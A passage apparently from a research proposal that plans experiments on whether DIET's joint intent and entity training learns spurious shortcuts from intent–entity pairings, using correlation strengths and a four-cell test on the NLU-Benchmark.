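|---|---|---|---|
| Intent labels improve the encoder in general | Gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |
| The model uses the pairing only when the words are unclear | Little or no gain | Gain | Little or no difference |
| The model uses the pairing as a shortcut | Little or no gain | Gain | Loss |

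Several of these could be true at once, so the size of each difference matters as well as its direction. If the entity-only model also does badly on clear requests that break the pairing, it has learned a shortcut from the wording, and joint training can't be the only cause. Testing the intent-only model would show whether DIET's small loss on intents remains when both versions have the same layers.

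Testing five correlation strengths is better than testing two because the effect may not grow evenly. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) shows that, early in the training of a two-layer network, a spurious feature's influence grows in proportion to the strength of its correlation. But in the tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues, the effect seemed to appear only above a threshold. Comparing 98%, where the training set contains 80 exceptions, with 100% would show how much a few exceptions help.

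Written requests give control over the pairings, but they can't show what DIET learned from the NLU-Benchmark. The four-cell test should also be run on the joint and entity-only versions trained on that dataset, with one of its intents in place of buy_item. If the joint version found more games than the entity-only version in requests to play but fewer in the other requests, that would be direct evidence for the explanation that Bunk and colleagues called likely.
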